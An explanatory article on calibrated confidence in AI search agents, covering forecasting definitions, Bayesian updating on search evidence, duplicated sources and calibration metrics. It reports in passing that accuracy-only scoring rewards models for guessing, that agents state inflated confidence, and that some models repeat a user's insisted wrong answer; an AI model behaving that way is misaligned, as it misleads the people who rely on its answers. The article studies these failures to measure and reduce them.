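# Calibrated confidence in AI search agents and how to test it

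## What does it mean for a search agent's confidence to be calibrated?

A search agent is a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, that looks things up before it answers. It writes queries for a search engine, reads the results, and repeats this until it settles on an answer. Many agents can also give a probability that the answer is right, such as 80%. An agent is calibrated if these probabilities match how often it is right, so that about 80% of the answers it gives at 80% confidence are right, and about 30% of those it gives at 30%.

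The idea of calibration comes from weather forecasting, where meteorologists and statisticians had settled the basic definitions by the early 1980s. Those definitions apply to search agents almost unchanged, but search raises the question of whether an agent's confidence is the probability that its answer is true or only that the pages it found support the answer.

### From question to stated confidence

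*K-BrowseComp* (Lee, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), a collection of test questions for agents that browse Korean websites, includes a question based on a mock university entrance exam from June 2018. Question 29 of the exam's Korean-language paper deals with a literary work, and the agent must find the title of the thirteenth poem in the tenth collection that the work's poet published while alive. The answer is "Flowers Rising Upward". A single search is unlikely to find it, but anyone who has the right pages can check it in minutes.

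An agent has to answer the question in stages. It might first send a query for the exam paper to the retriever, the component that returns a list of documents for each query. The agent opens one of the results and finds the work and the poet's name. It then searches for the poet's bibliography and picks the tenth book. Finally, it searches for that book's table of contents, counts down to the thirteenth entry, and writes its answer. The full record of the question, queries, pages, and answer is the agent's trajectory.

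An agent states its confidence at the end, if its instructions ask for it. In *The Confidence Dichotomy* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), a study of calibration in agents that use tools, the agents write a number from 0 to 100 inside a pair of tags. This number is the agent's stated confidence in its final answer. It has to cover the whole answer, even if the agent has excellent evidence for the poet's name and poor evidence for the order of the books.

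Suppose the agent answers "Flowers Rising Upward" with 85% confidence. In Lee and colleagues' procedure, a second language model extracts the answer and compares it with the gold answer, which the question's writers recorded. The two match, so the agent was right. But the match doesn't show whether 85% was a good estimate, because a right answer is also compatible with 40%.

### The definition

To judge the number, one has to gather all the answers the agent gave at 85% and count. Write *c* for the stated confidence and let *Y* be 1 when the answer is right and 0 when it is wrong. The agent is calibrated if

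Pr(*Y* = 1 | *c* = *p*) = *p*

for every value *p* that it uses. In words: among the answers given with confidence *p*, a share *p* is right. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, a survey of the field, give the definition in this form and trace it to the literature on forecasters.

In the best-known definition, from *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, the statistician A. P. Dawid (1982) calls a forecaster well calibrated if, in the long run, it rains on 30 percent of the days to which the forecaster gave a 30 percent chance of rain, and likewise for other values. A calibration curve plots the observed share against the forecast, and for a calibrated forecaster it is the diagonal. *On Comparing Probability Forecasters* (DeGroot and Fienberg, 1983) explains the practical meaning, which is that one can accept such a forecaster's predictions at face value.

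Real forecasters are often not well calibrated. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, the paper behind the Brier score, tabulated 85 rain forecasts. It rained about half the time when the forecast probability was between 80 and 100%, and 7% of the time when it was below 20%. Rain was more common when the forecast probability was higher, but the highest probabilities were far too high, which is overconfidence. Brier suggested that the forecaster adjust the probability scale to correct this.

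Dawid also argued that it is rarely sensible to treat a forecast as an estimate of some "true" probability of rain on a particular day. Similarly, "Flowers Rising Upward" either is the thirteenth poem or it isn't, and an agent's 85% confidence sums up how strongly the evidence supports that answer. Only a run of comparable answers can show whether such figures are trustworthy.

### Calibration, accuracy and discrimination

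An agent can be wrong most of the time and still be calibrated if its confidence is low enough, and the most accurate agent can still be badly overconfident. Lee and colleagues' results on 300 hand-checked questions show that accuracy and calibration are only loosely related. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GLM-5.1 and GPT-5.4-mini all answered between 30 and 31% of the questions correctly, but their calibration errors (the typical gap between confidence and accuracy, in percentage points) were 17.7, 27.1 and 37.9. GPT-5.5 was the most accurate agent by a wide margin, at 45.7%, but its calibration error of 31.9 was worse than that of Gemma-4-31B, which answered only 23.3% correctly.

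An agent can also be perfectly calibrated without helping the user tell which answers are more likely to be correct. For example, an agent that answers 39 of every 100 questions correctly is perfectly calibrated if it gives every answer 39% confidence. Dawid made the same point about a forecaster who always quotes the long-run frequency of rain, and DeGroot and Fienberg called such a forecaster well calibrated "but clearly useless".

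What the constant agent lacks is discrimination, the ability of confidence to separate right answers from wrong ones. Here are three imaginary agents, each with 39 right answers out of 100:

| Agent | Stated confidence | Calibrated? | Separates right from wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 39% on all 100 answers | Yes | Not at all |
| Sorting | 90% on 40 answers, of which 36 are right; 5% on 60 answers, of which 3 are right | Yes | Mostly |
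| Inflated | 95% on the 39 right answers; 85% on the 61 wrong ones | No | Perfectly |

A user of the sorting agent can act on 40 answers and ignore the rest. DeGroot and Fienberg called this advantage over the constant agent "refinement". If two forecasters are both calibrated, A is at least as refined as B if a random procedure that uses no other information about the weather could turn A's forecasts into B's. Replacing each of the sorting agent's numbers with 39% produces the constant agent's forecasts, but no such procedure can recover the 90s and 5s from the 39s. The most refined forecaster gives only 0% or 100% and is always right.

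A user who takes the inflated agent's 85% at face value will accept 61 wrong answers, but one who has studied its record can use 90% as the cutoff for accepting answers and get every decision right.

Real search agents tend to resemble it in a milder form. *BrowseConf* (2025), a paper on web agents, reports stated confidence on BrowseComp, a set of very hard browsing questions. No model was more than 53% accurate on answers it gave with 90–94% confidence. Poorly calibrated confidence can still be informative, though. Accuracy was close to zero when confidence was below 70%, and more than double the overall average when it was above 95%. An agent with inflated but well-ordered numbers may only need them rescaled, whereas the constant agent needs a new way to tell its good answers from its bad ones.

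### Calibrated on which questions, and with which search engine?

The probability in the definition depends on the collection of questions and on the set-up, meaning the model, the retriever, the documents it can reach, and the number of searches the agent may make. Changing any of these changes the share of right answers, but the agent's stated confidence may stay the same.

Xuan and colleagues tested one small agent, the 3-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-3B, trained to search with rewards for correct answers. They used three question sets with a retriever over a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, then used one of the sets again with live web search. The first two columns of numbers below are theirs. The last column is the sum of the first two, which gives the highest average confidence consistent with the results, and the exact average if the agent was overconfident at every confidence level.

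| Questions and source | Right answers | Expected calibration error | Implied average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, Wikipedia 2018 | 27.4% | 69.9 points | 97% |
| SimpleQA-verified, Wikipedia 2018 | 34.8% | 61.0 points | 96% |
| Natural Questions, Wikipedia 2018 | 43.1% | 52.8 points | 96% |
| SimpleQA-verified, live web | 76.2% | 21.3 points | 97% |

On the same 1,000 SimpleQA-verified questions, the calibration error fell by almost two thirds when the agent got a better search engine. But its implied confidence barely changed, and seems to have been about 96 or 97% in every setting. The error shrank because the agent got more answers right with web search. Anyone who saw only the last row might think the agent is only moderately overconfident, but on an obscure topic that the web covers badly, its confidence could be as far off as it was with the old Wikipedia.

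Stronger agents' accuracy varies just as much between tests. GPT-5.5 has a reported accuracy of 84.4% on BrowseComp, but Lee and colleagues measured 45.7% on the Korean questions with a budget of ten searches. The set-ups may differ as well as the questions, so the drop can't be attributed to language or culture alone. If GPT-5.5 always reported 84% confidence, it would look almost perfectly calibrated on the first test but be about 38 points overconfident on the second.

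Pooling results from easy and hard questions can completely hide miscalibration. Suppose half the questions in a test are easy lookups, which the agent gets right 95% of the time, and half are obscure, which it gets right 25% of the time. If it reports 60% confidence on every question, it is exactly calibrated on the whole test, but its confidence is 35 points too low on the easy half and 35 points too high on the obscure half. A user who asks mostly obscure questions will therefore get mostly overconfident answers.

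Dawid's main theorem concerns a much stricter standard. It applies to a forecaster whose probabilities obey the laws of probability and who learns each day's outcome before making the next forecast. Such a forecaster must expect to be calibrated on any long selection of days, such as the days that follow rain, as long as the choice of each day doesn't depend on that day's outcome. Dawid found this conclusion awkward because no realistic forecaster would trust their own calibration that far. The stricter standard is still useful for testing an agent. One can select the questions about poetry, or those where the first search returned nothing, and check whether answers given with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time.

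### What the confidence is about

When a search agent gives an answer 85% confidence, the number could mean the probability that the answer is true, that the sources it found support the answer, or that it has searched enough. These three claims are easy to confuse because they are often all true or all false.

In the poem example, the agent might find a fan site that lists the poet's collections but leaves out an early book. The tenth title on the list is therefore the eleventh collection. The agent looks up that book, counts correctly, and answers with its thirteenth poem. The answer follows from the pages it read, but it is wrong. The agent could reasonably be 95% confident that its sources support the answer, but 95% would be far too high for its confidence that the answer is true.

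Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2025), in *Faithfulness-Aware Uncertainty Quantification for Fact-Checking the Output of Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, draw this distinction for systems that fetch documents and answer from them. They call a claim faithful if the retrieved documents entail it, and factual if it is true. The two come together in one equation:

Pr(true) = Pr(faithful) × Pr(true | faithful) + Pr(unfaithful) × Pr(true | unfaithful)

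Suppose the agent in the poem example is 95% likely to have read its pages correctly, and bibliographies on sites like this one name the right book 70% of the time. Suppose also that if the agent misread something, it still has a 10% chance of giving the right title. The probability that its answer is true is then 0.95 × 0.70 + 0.05 × 0.10, or 67%. An agent that reports 95% confidence is 28 percentage points overconfident, because it has accounted for its own reading errors but not for errors in the source.

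Conversely, a model may give a true answer that it learned in training but that none of the retrieved pages supports. Fadeeva and colleagues object to methods that count such an answer as a hallucination, meaning a plausible falsehood. They also describe a subtler failure, in which the system picks a name that appears in the documents but doesn't answer the question.

"I have searched enough" means that further searching isn't worthwhile. An agent that stops at the first page may get the right answer by luck without having searched enough. An agent may also have searched enough and still have good reason for low confidence. If the early book survives in no catalogue and the available lists disagree, another twenty queries may change nothing, and the agent should stop and give 40%. Agents seem prone to confuse this claim with the others. Xuan and colleagues suggest that an agent treats searching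 as a kind of due diligence and takes getting results as a sign that its answer is correct. This is their interpretation of why search inflates confidence, and they did not test it separately.

A user nearly always needs to know how likely the answer is to be true, not just how likely it is to match the source. Someone who asks for the title of a poem wants the actual title, and can't discount a 95% confidence figure that rests on an unstated assumption that a fan site is accurate. A historian might instead ask what a particular newspaper printed, but then the source's contents are the fact in question.

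Short-answer tests such as *K-BrowseComp* compare the agent's answer with a gold answer, so they score truth, or at least agreement with the people who wrote the key. To guard against errors in the key, Lee and colleagues manually inspected the cases where an agent gave a concrete answer that differed from it. According to Fadeeva and colleagues, most benchmarks for systems that answer from retrieved documents instead score faithfulness to those documents. Confidence that passes a faithfulness test may be a good guide to what the pages contain but a poor guide to what is true. Benchmarks probably score faithfulness partly because checking truth is laborious when no gold answer exists. When Fadeeva and colleagues had a search-equipped model label individual claims, its "true" labels were correct about 90% of the time, but its "false" and "unverifiable" labels were correct only about 40% of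 the time, and people had to check those by hand.

In what follows, an agent's confidence means its probability that the answer is true, with the gold answer as the usual stand-in for truth.

### Why right-or-wrong scoring rewards guessing

Most agents are trained and ranked under rules that give them little reason to state their confidence accurately. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains the incentive. If a right answer earns one point while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing, a guess with a 20% chance of being right is worth 0.2 points on average, so declining to answer is never the best choice, however weak the evidence. An outcome reward, the training signal that depends only on whether the final answer is right, creates the same incentive on every practice question. It also ignores the stated confidence, so a wrong answer at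 99% scores the same as a wrong answer at 20%. Search does not remove the incentive, because guessing still scores better whenever the agent fails to find the answer. Right-or-wrong scoring therefore fails Brier's 1950 requirement that a scoring scheme should not push forecasters into saying something other than what they think. The effect shows up in published rankings. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the argument, compares two OpenAI models on the short factual questions of SimpleQA. The model o4-mini scored slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, even though o4-mini answered almost everything and got more than three quarters of it wrong, while GPT-5-mini abstained often and made far fewer errors.

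## How should confidence change as the agent finds evidence?

A calibrated agent should become more confident when it finds good evidence for an answer, and less confident when it looks for such evidence and finds none. It can use probability theory to calculate the size of each change if it can estimate how often it would have found the same evidence for a wrong answer. To estimate that, it needs some idea of how searches go wrong.

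### Where an answer can go wrong

In the earlier example, the agent has to identify a poet from a mock exam and then find the thirteenth poem in the poet's tenth collection. It could fail in at least six ways:

| Source of error | In the poem example | Can more searching reduce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous question | It is unclear whether a volume of selected poems counts as a collection | Rarely; the user has to say what they meant |
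| Poor query | The agent searches for the wrong month's exam | Yes, if the agent changes the query |
| Missing or outdated source | No page within reach lists the poet's early book | Only if a better source exists |
| False source | A fan site leaves out a book | Yes, if another site has its own information |
| Misreading | The agent miscounts the table of contents | A little; rereading the page is better |
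| Wrong inference | The exam quotes two writers and the agent picks the wrong one | A little; checking the reasoning is better |

An agent that has misunderstood the question may find many good pages that support the answer to a different question. This seems to be common. *EMBERS* (2026), a study of deep-research systems, which search at length to answer hard questions, identified where the earliest uncorrected error occurred in each of 384 wrong runs. The system made that error when breaking the question into subquestions in 65.6% of the runs, while searching in 24.2%, and in its final reasoning in 10.2%. If other agents fail in similar proportions, counting supporting pages will miss many of their errors.

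When the question itself is ambiguous, the agent should ask the user. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, Matsnev (2026) had agents separately report their confidence in the next action and their uncertainty about whether the request was complete at every step. If that uncertainty passed a threshold, the agent asked for clarification. Matsnev tested this in a simulated household where half the tasks lacked a necessary detail. The agents were scored by F1, which combines the share of an agent's questions that were needed with the share of incomplete tasks on which it asked. Across five models, F1 was 73% higher on average than with a method that reported a single confidence number. If a search agent reports only that it is 40% confident, the user can't tell whether to supply a missing detail or distrust the sources.

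Sometimes the agent has the right evidence and still fails to revise its answer. *SearchAuditor* (2026) sorts search agents' failures by root cause. One category covers agents that commit to a candidate answer that only partly fits the question, or keep one after finding stronger evidence against it.

### How much should one page count?

Suppose the agent gives a candidate answer a 30% chance of being right and looks for a page that supports it. Such a page turns up with probability 0.8 if the candidate is right and 0.2 if it is wrong. Out of 100 cases like this, the candidate is right in 30, and the agent finds a supporting page in 24 of them. It is wrong in 70, and the agent finds a page in 14 of them. So when a page turns up, the candidate is right in 24 cases out of 38:

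Pr(right | page) = (0.30 × 0.8) / (0.30 × 0.8 + 0.70 × 0.2) ≈ 0.63

This is Bayes' rule, which is easier to apply to several pages using odds, the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. The odds start at 0.30/0.70, or 0.43. Each independent supporting page multiplies them by a likelihood ratio of 0.8/0.2, or 4. A search that finds no supporting page multiplies them by 0.2/0.8, or one quarter.

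| What the agent has found | Odds | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.43 | 0.30 |
| One supporting page | 1.71 | 0.63 |
| Two independent supporting pages | 6.86 | 0.87 |
| Three independent supporting pages | 27.4 | 0.96 |
| Three supporting pages, two of them copies of the first | 1.71 | 0.63 |
| No supporting page, after looking for one | 0.11 | 0.10 |

An agent that only counts supporting pages gets the last two rows wrong. It counts the copies as two more confirmations and ignores the failed search.

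The likelihood ratio also depends on the query. If the agent searches for its own candidate by name, it will probably find something that looks like support even when the candidate is wrong. If the probability of finding such a page is 0.8 when the candidate is right and 0.6, instead of 0.2, when it is wrong, one page raises the confidence only from 0.30 to 0.36. Agents often search this way. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026), a study of whether search agents discover answers or only check their guesses, found that for every model, the key information in more than half of the queries first appeared in the model's own reasoning and not in a retrieved page.

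### Pages that share an origin

Copying is common, at least in the news. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) examined 200,000 English news articles from 2017 to 2019 and found that 18.9% had a near-copy at another outlet. The true share is higher, because many articles' copies were not in the sample. The paper's detector, which compares wording, caught 92% of lightly edited reprints but none of the 200 articles rewritten by a language model, so an agent can't rely on text comparison to find every copy.

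Many pages are neither copies nor fully independent. Two newspapers may have interviewed the same witness, for example, and each may have made its own mistakes in reporting what the witness said. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, model this case exactly. Each source in their model gives several reports, and each report may garble the source. Applying the model to the example above gives these values for three supporting pages with a common source:

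| Correlation between the pages' errors | Confidence after three supporting pages |
|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 0.96 |
| 0.3 | 0.80 |
| 0.6 | 0.70 |
| 1 (copies) | 0.63 |

The best models can do this arithmetic when given the correlation. Shao and colleagues gave four commercial models the full details of how the reports arose. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol weighed the reports almost perfectly. Claude Haiku 5.5, with reasoning switched off, counted three reports that were bound to agree as 2.9 independent reports, when it should have counted them as one. A popular remedy is to tell the model to count each source only once. Opus and Sol followed this instruction, but it made their answers worse when the reports were in fact independent, because they discarded real evidence.

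In a real search, the agent has to notice for itself when several reports share an origin. Metales and colleagues gave four models claims about invented people, so the models had only the reports to go on. After one report, Llama 3.2 accepted 6% of the false claims and phi4 accepted 21%. After three identical reports from different outlets, they accepted 71% and 90%. A note that all the reports were reprints of one wire story made no significant difference to either model. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 76% of the false claims after three copies, but none once it had the note. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 93% after a single report.

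All four of these models are small or out of date, but a stronger one, GPT-5.5, made a similar mistake with medical trials. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (Krishna, Harit and colleagues, 2026) tested it on cases where one trial had led to several publications. When asked directly which of two new papers came from an independent trial, GPT-5.5 was right in all ten attempts on each of three medical topics. But when it had to weigh the evidence for a claim, it marked a second paper from the same trial as independent corroboration in all five attempts on each topic. On each of two further topics, an instruction to group papers by trial reduced the error from four attempts in five to none. Five topics are too few to show how often this happens, but they show that a model can correctly identify papers from the same trial when asked and still count them as independent evidence.

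### Failed searches

A failed search should lower confidence more when the search was more likely to succeed. In the example, confidence fell from 0.30 to 0.10 because a right answer would have produced a supporting page 80% of the time. For an obscure topic, a supporting page might turn up only 30% of the time for a right answer and 10% for a wrong one, and a failed search would then lower confidence only to 0.25. *Split the Labor* (2026), on combining evidence from several sources, applies the same rule to single sources, so that if a well-informed source would probably have named the answer and doesn't, the omission is evidence against the answer.

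A failed search also lowers the chance that the next one will succeed. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) gives a formula for this. Let *p* be the probability that the information is anywhere in the records, and *s* the probability that a single search finds it if it is there. After *k* failed searches, the next one succeeds with probability

*q*(*k*) = *ps*(1 − *s*)^*k* / (1 − *p* + *p*(1 − *s*)^*k*)

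With *p* = 0.7 and *s* = 0.5, the first search has a 35% chance of success. After one, two and three failures, the next search's chance drops to 27%, 18% and 11%. After the third failure, the probability that the information is there at all has fallen from 70% to 23%.

The formula assumes that each search is independent of the others, but real agents often repeat themselves. *Agentic Search in the Wild* (2026) analyzed more than 14 million real search requests and found that near-repeats of earlier queries made up about a third of the moves in fact-finding sessions. Ten failures of almost the same query are little more evidence than one failure, just as ten copies of an article are little more evidence than one copy.

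Even when failed searches sharply lower an agent's confidence, its original candidate may still be the best one it has. An experiment in *LiveBrowseComp* suggests that agents handle this badly. It used BrowseComp-Plus, which pairs BrowseComp questions with a fixed collection of documents and labels the ones that support each answer. With the supporting documents removed, six models could search as usual but could not find real support for the right answer. On average, they answered 6.2% of the questions correctly at least once in four tries. The same models managed 26.1% closed-book, using only what they had learned in training. The remaining documents included misleading ones that looked relevant, so false leads may have done as much damage as the failed searches.

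### Why calibrated steps do not give a calibrated answer

Lin and colleagues prove that rating each step of a search separately and multiplying the ratings can give the wrong overall confidence, even when the rating of every step is perfectly calibrated. In the poem example, an agent that is 90% sure of each of four steps would get an overall confidence of 66% this way.

Their proof uses two steps that each succeed with probability 1/2. The product is 1/4. But suppose that one coin decides both steps, and both succeed on heads. The chance that both succeed is then 1/2. If the first step succeeds on heads and the second on tails, the chance is 0. The rating of 1/2 is right for each step in both cases, and the product is wrong in both. For any two steps with success probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂ and correlation *ρ*,

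Pr(both succeed) = *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ* √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)) √(*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Search steps can easily depend on each other. If the agent takes both the list of books and the table of contents from the same website, the accuracy of both depends on how reliable that site is. To find the probability that every step succeeds, the agent needs to multiply the probabilities that each step succeeds *given that all the earlier ones did*.

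Even this only works if the agent can't repair a failed step, as the proof assumes, but search agents often can. For example, an agent that picks the wrong poet may discover that this poet published only six collections, and go back. Suppose each of two steps succeeds 90% of the time, independently, and the agent catches and corrects 40% of its errors in the first step. The chance of a right answer is then about 85%, while multiplying the two success rates gives 81%.

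There is little evidence on how strongly success at one step of a real agent's run is linked to success at the others. On ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, Lin and colleagues found a positive link for both models they tested, and multiplying the steps' success rates underestimated the success rate of all but the shortest runs. On chains of factual questions, they found a small link in only one of four conditions. If positive links make the product too low, they can't explain why an agent's multiplied confidence ratings come out far too high. The agent's ratings of the individual steps are probably inflated.

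Ratings from early in a run may also refer to a line of search that the agent later drops. *Last Step Matters* (2026) found that confidence became informative only near the end of a run. Compared with its average over the first 70% of the run, confidence near the end was 15 points higher in successful runs and 6 points lower in failed ones.

### How models revise their answers

Language models do not follow Bayes' rule closely, as Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) found across a range of tests in *From Prompts to Posteriors*. One common departure is to give too little weight to what the model believed beforehand. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, measured this by proposing answers to problems that a model could also try on its own. In their account,

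final log-odds = *w* × prior log-odds + weight of the new evidence

Bayes' rule requires *w* = 1. On arithmetic problems, nine models had values between 0.20 and 0.65. If a search agent had *w* = 0.4, the supporting page from the worked example would raise a candidate from 0.30 to 0.74 instead of 0.63, a fairly small error. But it would raise a candidate from 0.05 to 0.55 instead of 0.17. Web research is very different from arithmetic, so these numbers are only illustrative, but a single page may be far too persuasive when it supports an unlikely answer. Kawada and Kellis also found models that correctly rejected a proposed answer when asked to check it, and then used it anyway.

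Conflicting evidence may have too little effect on a model's confidence. In *From Evidence to Belief* (2025), supporting evidence made every model more confident, but conflicting evidence made the models less accurate without significantly changing their confidence. Larger models are not always more cautious. *BayesBench* (2026) found that they could move too far towards certainty in a task about coin tosses.

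When sources disagree, models' answers depend partly on the type of source. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open-weight models pairs of tables that disagreed about some detail of a fictional person, building or event. The models generally favored government agencies most, then newspapers, then private individuals and social media users. This order is reasonable, but repeating the less credible source's claim could reverse the models' preference. Most models also usually chose one of the two tables, even when they could reply that the question had no answer. Extra training reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79.2% and kept at least 72.5% of the original preferences between sources.

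A model's own earlier answer can also keep it from following the evidence. Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026), in *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, asked four open-weight models the questions in BrowseComp-Plus without any sources and collected their wrong answers. They then asked each question again with passages that contained the right answer. In some conversations, the model's wrong answer already appeared as a confident statement. In others, the user claimed to be certain of the wrong answer and asked the model to confirm it. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with giving the model the same passages without an earlier answer.

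| Model | Confident earlier answer | User insists |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron | −16.1 | −32.9 |
| gpt-oss | −2.0 | −12.6 |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.0 | −3.5 |
| Gemma | −1.1 | −2.4 |

A Bayesian agent would have all zeros in the first column, because the model's earlier guess came from what it already knew and seeing it again adds no new evidence. Three of the four models came close to this, and only Nemotron had a large loss. The right response to a user's insistence is less clear, because a real user might know something the model doesn't. Nemotron mostly gave in and repeated the wrong answer, whereas gpt-oss more often declined to answer. In some of these cases, gpt-oss may have declined only because it could not confirm what the user asked it to.

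The earlier answer did more harm when the evidence was poor. Gemma sensibly declined to answer 383 questions when the pages were on topic but did not contain the answer. But when the conversation also included its own wrong answer, stated confidently, it gave that answer to 160 of those questions.

Pagadala and colleagues also let Qwen3.5 and Nemotron search for themselves on about 25 questions. When a page with the answer was at the top of the first results, the agents opened a decisive source in fewer than half of the runs. Putting the decisive passage directly into the conversation worked much better, raising accuracy by 51.0 points for Qwen3.5 and 22.4 points for Nemotron compared with an irrelevant passage. Nemotron gained less largely because it often failed to stop searching. In 19 of 51 runs, it had the decisive passage from the start but kept searching until it reached its limit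 of 20 rounds and gave no answer.

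## Which measures show whether confidence matches correctness?

The common measures of calibration all use the confidence the agent stated for each answer and whether that answer was right. They combine these two facts differently, so an agent can score perfectly on one measure and badly on another.

Suppose a search agent answers 100 questions and uses only three confidence values:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Share right | Gap |
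|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 40 | 24 | 60% | 35 points |
| 80% | 30 | 12 | 40% | 40 points |
| 30% | 30 | 3 | 10% | 20 points |
| All answers (average 71%) | 100 | 39 | 39% | 32 points |

This is the forecasters' calibration curve as a table. Machine learning papers usually draw it as a graph and call it a reliability diagram. Points below the diagonal mean overconfidence, and all three of this agent's points lie well below it. But the share of right answers still rises with confidence, so the agent's confidence scores are somewhat informative. Unlike many published graphs, a table shows how many answers each point is based on.

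### Average gaps between confidence and accuracy

The expected calibration error, or ECE, condenses the table into one number. If group *k* contains *n*ₖ of the *N* answers, with average confidence *c*ₖ and share right *a*ₖ, then

ECE = Σ (*n*ₖ/*N*) × |*a*ₖ − *c*ₖ|

For this agent, ECE is 0.40 × 0.35 + 0.30 × 0.40 + 0.30 × 0.20 = 0.32. This equals the difference between average confidence and accuracy, 71% minus 39%, because the agent is overconfident in every group. If an agent were overconfident in some groups and underconfident in others, its ECE would be larger than the difference between its average confidence and its accuracy. ECE ignores the direction of each gap, so it can't show by itself whether an agent is overconfident or underconfident.

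The root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error squares the gaps before averaging them and then takes the square root:

√(0.40 × 0.35² + 0.30 × 0.40² + 0.30 × 0.20²) = √0.109 ≈ 0.33

Here the two measures nearly agree because the three gaps are of similar size. They differ more when confidence is far from accuracy on a few answers. If an agent were perfectly calibrated on 90 answers and 80 points overconfident on the other ten, its ECE would be 0.08, but its RMS error would be 0.25. Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, prefer squared gaps because extreme miscalibration tends to do the most harm.

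Papers often report "calibration error" without naming the version, so readers have to check which measure was used. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a test of 2,500 very hard academic questions, reports RMS calibration errors above 70% for every model tested in early 2025. Lee and colleagues used ECE for their Korean browsing questions.

Both measures have the same weakness, because an agent can score well by always giving its overall accuracy as its confidence. The constant agent described earlier, which gives every answer 39%, has an ECE of exactly 0 on these 100 answers. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that a model can push its ECE towards zero this way.

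A rescaled agent says 60%, 40% and 10% where the overconfident agent said 95%, 80% and 30%. Its ECE is also 0, and neither ECE nor the RMS error can distinguish it from the constant agent. Yet the rescaled agent lets a user separate 40 answers that are mostly right from 30 that are almost all wrong, and the constant agent does not.

### The Brier score

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated confidence *c* and the outcome *y*, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

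Brier score = (1/*N*) × Σ (*c* − *y*)²

Each right answer at 95% adds 0.05², or 0.0025, and each wrong one adds 0.95², or 0.9025. The 40 answers at 95% add 14.5 in total, those at 80% add 12.0, and those at 30% add 3.9. The sum is 30.4, which gives a Brier score of 0.304. Almost half of the score comes from the 16 wrong answers at 95%.

The constant agent has a Brier score of 0.238 and the rescaled agent 0.195. Lower is better, so the score correctly ranks the rescaled agent first. It ranks the overconfident agent last. Someone who trusted that agent's stated confidence would be worse off than someone who assumed 39% for every answer, even though a constant 39% doesn't distinguish better answers from worse ones.

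The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 how to split the Brier score into three terms:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + base-rate term

With *a* for the overall share of right answers, the terms are

- reliability = Σ (*n*ₖ/*N*) × (*a*ₖ − *c*ₖ)² = 0.109
- resolution = Σ (*n*ₖ/*N*) × (*a*ₖ − *a*)² = 0.043
- base-rate term = *a* × (1 − *a*) = 0.39 × 0.61 = 0.238

and 0.109 − 0.043 + 0.238 = 0.304. The name "reliability" is confusing, because a high value is bad. It is the square of the RMS calibration error.

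Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* derives the terms in a way that makes them easier to understand. Reliability is the overconfident agent's score minus the rescaled agent's, 0.304 − 0.195, which is how much the wrong confidence numbers worsen the score. Resolution is the constant agent's score minus the rescaled agent's, 0.238 − 0.195, which is how much sorting the answers into better and worse groups improves the score. The base-rate term is the constant agent's own score.

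The split matters because statistical correction can fix poor reliability but cannot improve resolution, as Zhu and Ebert, who work on weather forecasts, explain. Correction could lower the overconfident agent's Brier score by up to 0.109. Its confidence would still be only modestly useful, with a score 18% below the constant agent's. To do better, the agent would have to distinguish more of its wrong answers from its correct ones.

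The base-rate term makes Brier scores hard to compare between tests. An agent that gets 95% of an easy test right and always says 95% scores 0.048, far better than the rescaled agent's 0.195, even though its confidence doesn't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. It is fairer to compare each agent with a simple baseline on the same questions. Siegert argues that the long-run average is often too weak a baseline when better information is easily available. For a search agent, the baseline might be its past accuracy on each type of question.

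### Why the Brier score rewards accurate confidence

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that an agent gets its best expected score by stating the true probability that its answer is right. Suppose that probability is *q* and the agent states *p*. With probability *q* the answer is right and the penalty is (1 − *p*)². Otherwise the penalty is *p*². The expected penalty is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

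The agent's choice of *p* affects only the first term on the right, which is smallest when *p* = *q*. If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, stating 60% gives an expected penalty of 0.24, and stating 95% gives 0.36.

Penalizing the absolute difference between confidence and outcome, instead of its square, rewards exaggeration. An answer with a 60% chance of being right would have an expected penalty of 0.48 if the agent said 60% and 0.40 if it said 100%. ECE isn't a proper scoring rule either. An agent that knows its chances on each question can report their average every time and still get a perfect ECE, so a low ECE is no evidence that an agent has reported everything it knows.

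### AUROC and coverage

AUROC measures only how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), a study of confidence in forecasts by language models, explains it as a bet that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. AUROC is the share of such bets one would win, with ties counting as half a win.

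The overconfident agent has 39 right answers and 61 wrong ones. Pairing each right answer with each wrong one gives 2,379 pairs. The right answer has higher confidence in 1,404 pairs, the two tie in 681, and the wrong answer has higher confidence in 294. The AUROC is therefore (1,404 + 681/2) / 2,379, or 0.73. The constant agent has an AUROC of 0.5, the same as chance.

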